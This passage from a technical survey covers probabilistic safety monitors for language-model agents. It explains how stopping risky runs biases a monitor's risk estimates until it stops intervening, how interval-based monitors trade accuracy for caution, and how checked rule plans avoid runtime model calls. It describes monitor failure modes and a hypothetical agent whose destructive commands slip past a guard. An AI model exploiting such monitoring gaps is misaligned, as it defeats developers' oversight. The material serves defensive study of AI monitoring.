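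Stopping runs creates a different problem, because nobody sees how a stopped run would have ended. Suppose the original log contains 100 runs in which the fork went into the microwave, and 34 of them became unsafe. The monitor now stops every such run. If the learner counts each stopped run as safe, the estimated risk falls to 34/200 after 100 stopped runs and to 34/680, or 0.05, after 580. The estimate then no longer exceeds the threshold of 0.05, so the monitor stops intervening, and about a third of these runs become unsafe again.

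The learner should instead leave out the transition that the monitor prevented. The estimate then stays at 0.34, even if a new language model never turns the microwave on. To detect such a change, the developer has to let some risky runs continue in a simulator or a copy of the system.

### Cautious estimates and changing agents

ProbGuard compares a point estimate with its threshold, so if the estimate is too low, the monitor may not intervene when it should. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses intervals instead. Its monitor has to infer the true state from noisy observations, much as an agent's monitor may receive only a message that a backup succeeded. It reports the highest risk consistent with both the observations and the intervals.

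In a test with two simulated robots, a monitor that used point estimates underestimated the risk on almost half of the observation sequences, while one that used intervals almost always overestimated it. On a larger version of the same test, each estimate took 20 milliseconds instead of 1.8. The interval monitor's advantage shrinks when the states are too coarse. In a snakes-and-ladders game where the researchers hid some of the variables from the learner, the interval monitor also underestimated the risk in some cases, though less often than the point-estimate monitor.

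The intervals can also become outdated when the agent changes. AgentGuard estimates probabilities from observed frequencies. If a learner gives old and new observations equal weight, a long history makes its estimates slow to change. Suppose the log-clearing agent has proposed 1,000 commands, 2% of them destructive, when a model update raises c to 8%. The estimate needs another 1,000 commands to reach 5%. By then, the agent has proposed about 80 more destructive commands, and about eight have got past the guard.

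The interval method of Skurka and colleagues is an adapted version of the linearly updating intervals described earlier. It gives each interval a "strength", the number of samples behind it, and computes each new bound as

new bound = (strength × old bound + new occurrences) / (strength + new samples)

The strength is a range. The method uses the upper end if the new data fit the old interval and the lower end if they conflict with it, so that conflicting data count for more. But both ends grow with every sample. Starting strengths of 5 and 10 become 1,005 and 1,010 after 1,000 commands, so it hardly matters which one the method uses. If 8 of the next 100 commands are destructive, the interval for c moves only from 2.0%–3.0% to 2.5%–3.4%. Capping the strength at 100 would move it to 5.0%–5.5%, which is closer to 8% but still too low.

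A cap or a sliding window makes the estimates adapt faster but makes them noisier. In a window of 200 commands, four destructive ones give a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 5%. Testing each new batch separately can be better. If c were still 2%, fewer than one in 1,000 batches of 100 commands would contain eight or more destructive ones. A developer who saw such a batch could discard the old log and start again.

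### Checking a plan before each run

Another option is not to call the language model during the run. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a list of if-then rules, and PRISM checks the list against an MDP of the environment before each run. If PRISM's result is inconclusive, Storm's result is used instead. The MDP is part of the problem description, so its probabilities don't have to be learned.

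In one test environment, a robot must visit three goals in order on a grid while another object patrols part of it. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7, and otherwise the robot slips to one side. The robot must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8 and avoid the moving object on each leg with probability at least 0.7. When the map changes, the system first checks whether the current rules still meet every requirement. If they don't, it tries the other rule lists in its library, and if none of those passes, the language model writes a new one. During the writing, PRISM's results show the model which requirements failed, where, and which rule allowed the bad move.

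This is the share of new environments in which the rules, written by Claude Haiku 5.5, passed the check:

| Environment | First attempt | After feedback and repair | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grids | 76% | 91% | 77% |
| Grids with a common layout | 43% | 89% | 60% |
| Pac-Man, long games | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mars rover, two sets | 0% and 33% | 100% | 0% |

In the rover tests, the rules controlled the rover's users, with the goal of making its scheduler grant two conflicting requests at once. The rules passed if the probability of this failure was at least 95% of the highest possible. The Pac-Man rules had to keep the probability of being caught at or below 0.56. This left almost no room for error, since even perfect play in the shorter of the two long games would have brought the probability only 0.009 below that limit.

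Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, compared with 808 seconds for generating a new one. Computing a new strategy for a single grid with PRISM took 15 to 103 times as long as checking a stored list. In simulated sequences of grids, stored lists were enough for about 85% of runs when the researchers chose the sequence and about 95% when they drew it at random.

Once a list has passed, its guarantee doesn't depend on how the language model behaves later, so a new model version can't invalidate it. But the method requires an accurate MDP of the environment and decisions simple enough to write as rules. A company server has no such MDP, and the log-clearing agent also has to interpret free text. A developer could still use checked rules for the scaffold's own decisions, such as when to retry and when to hand over to a person, though the MDP would then contain estimated probabilities.
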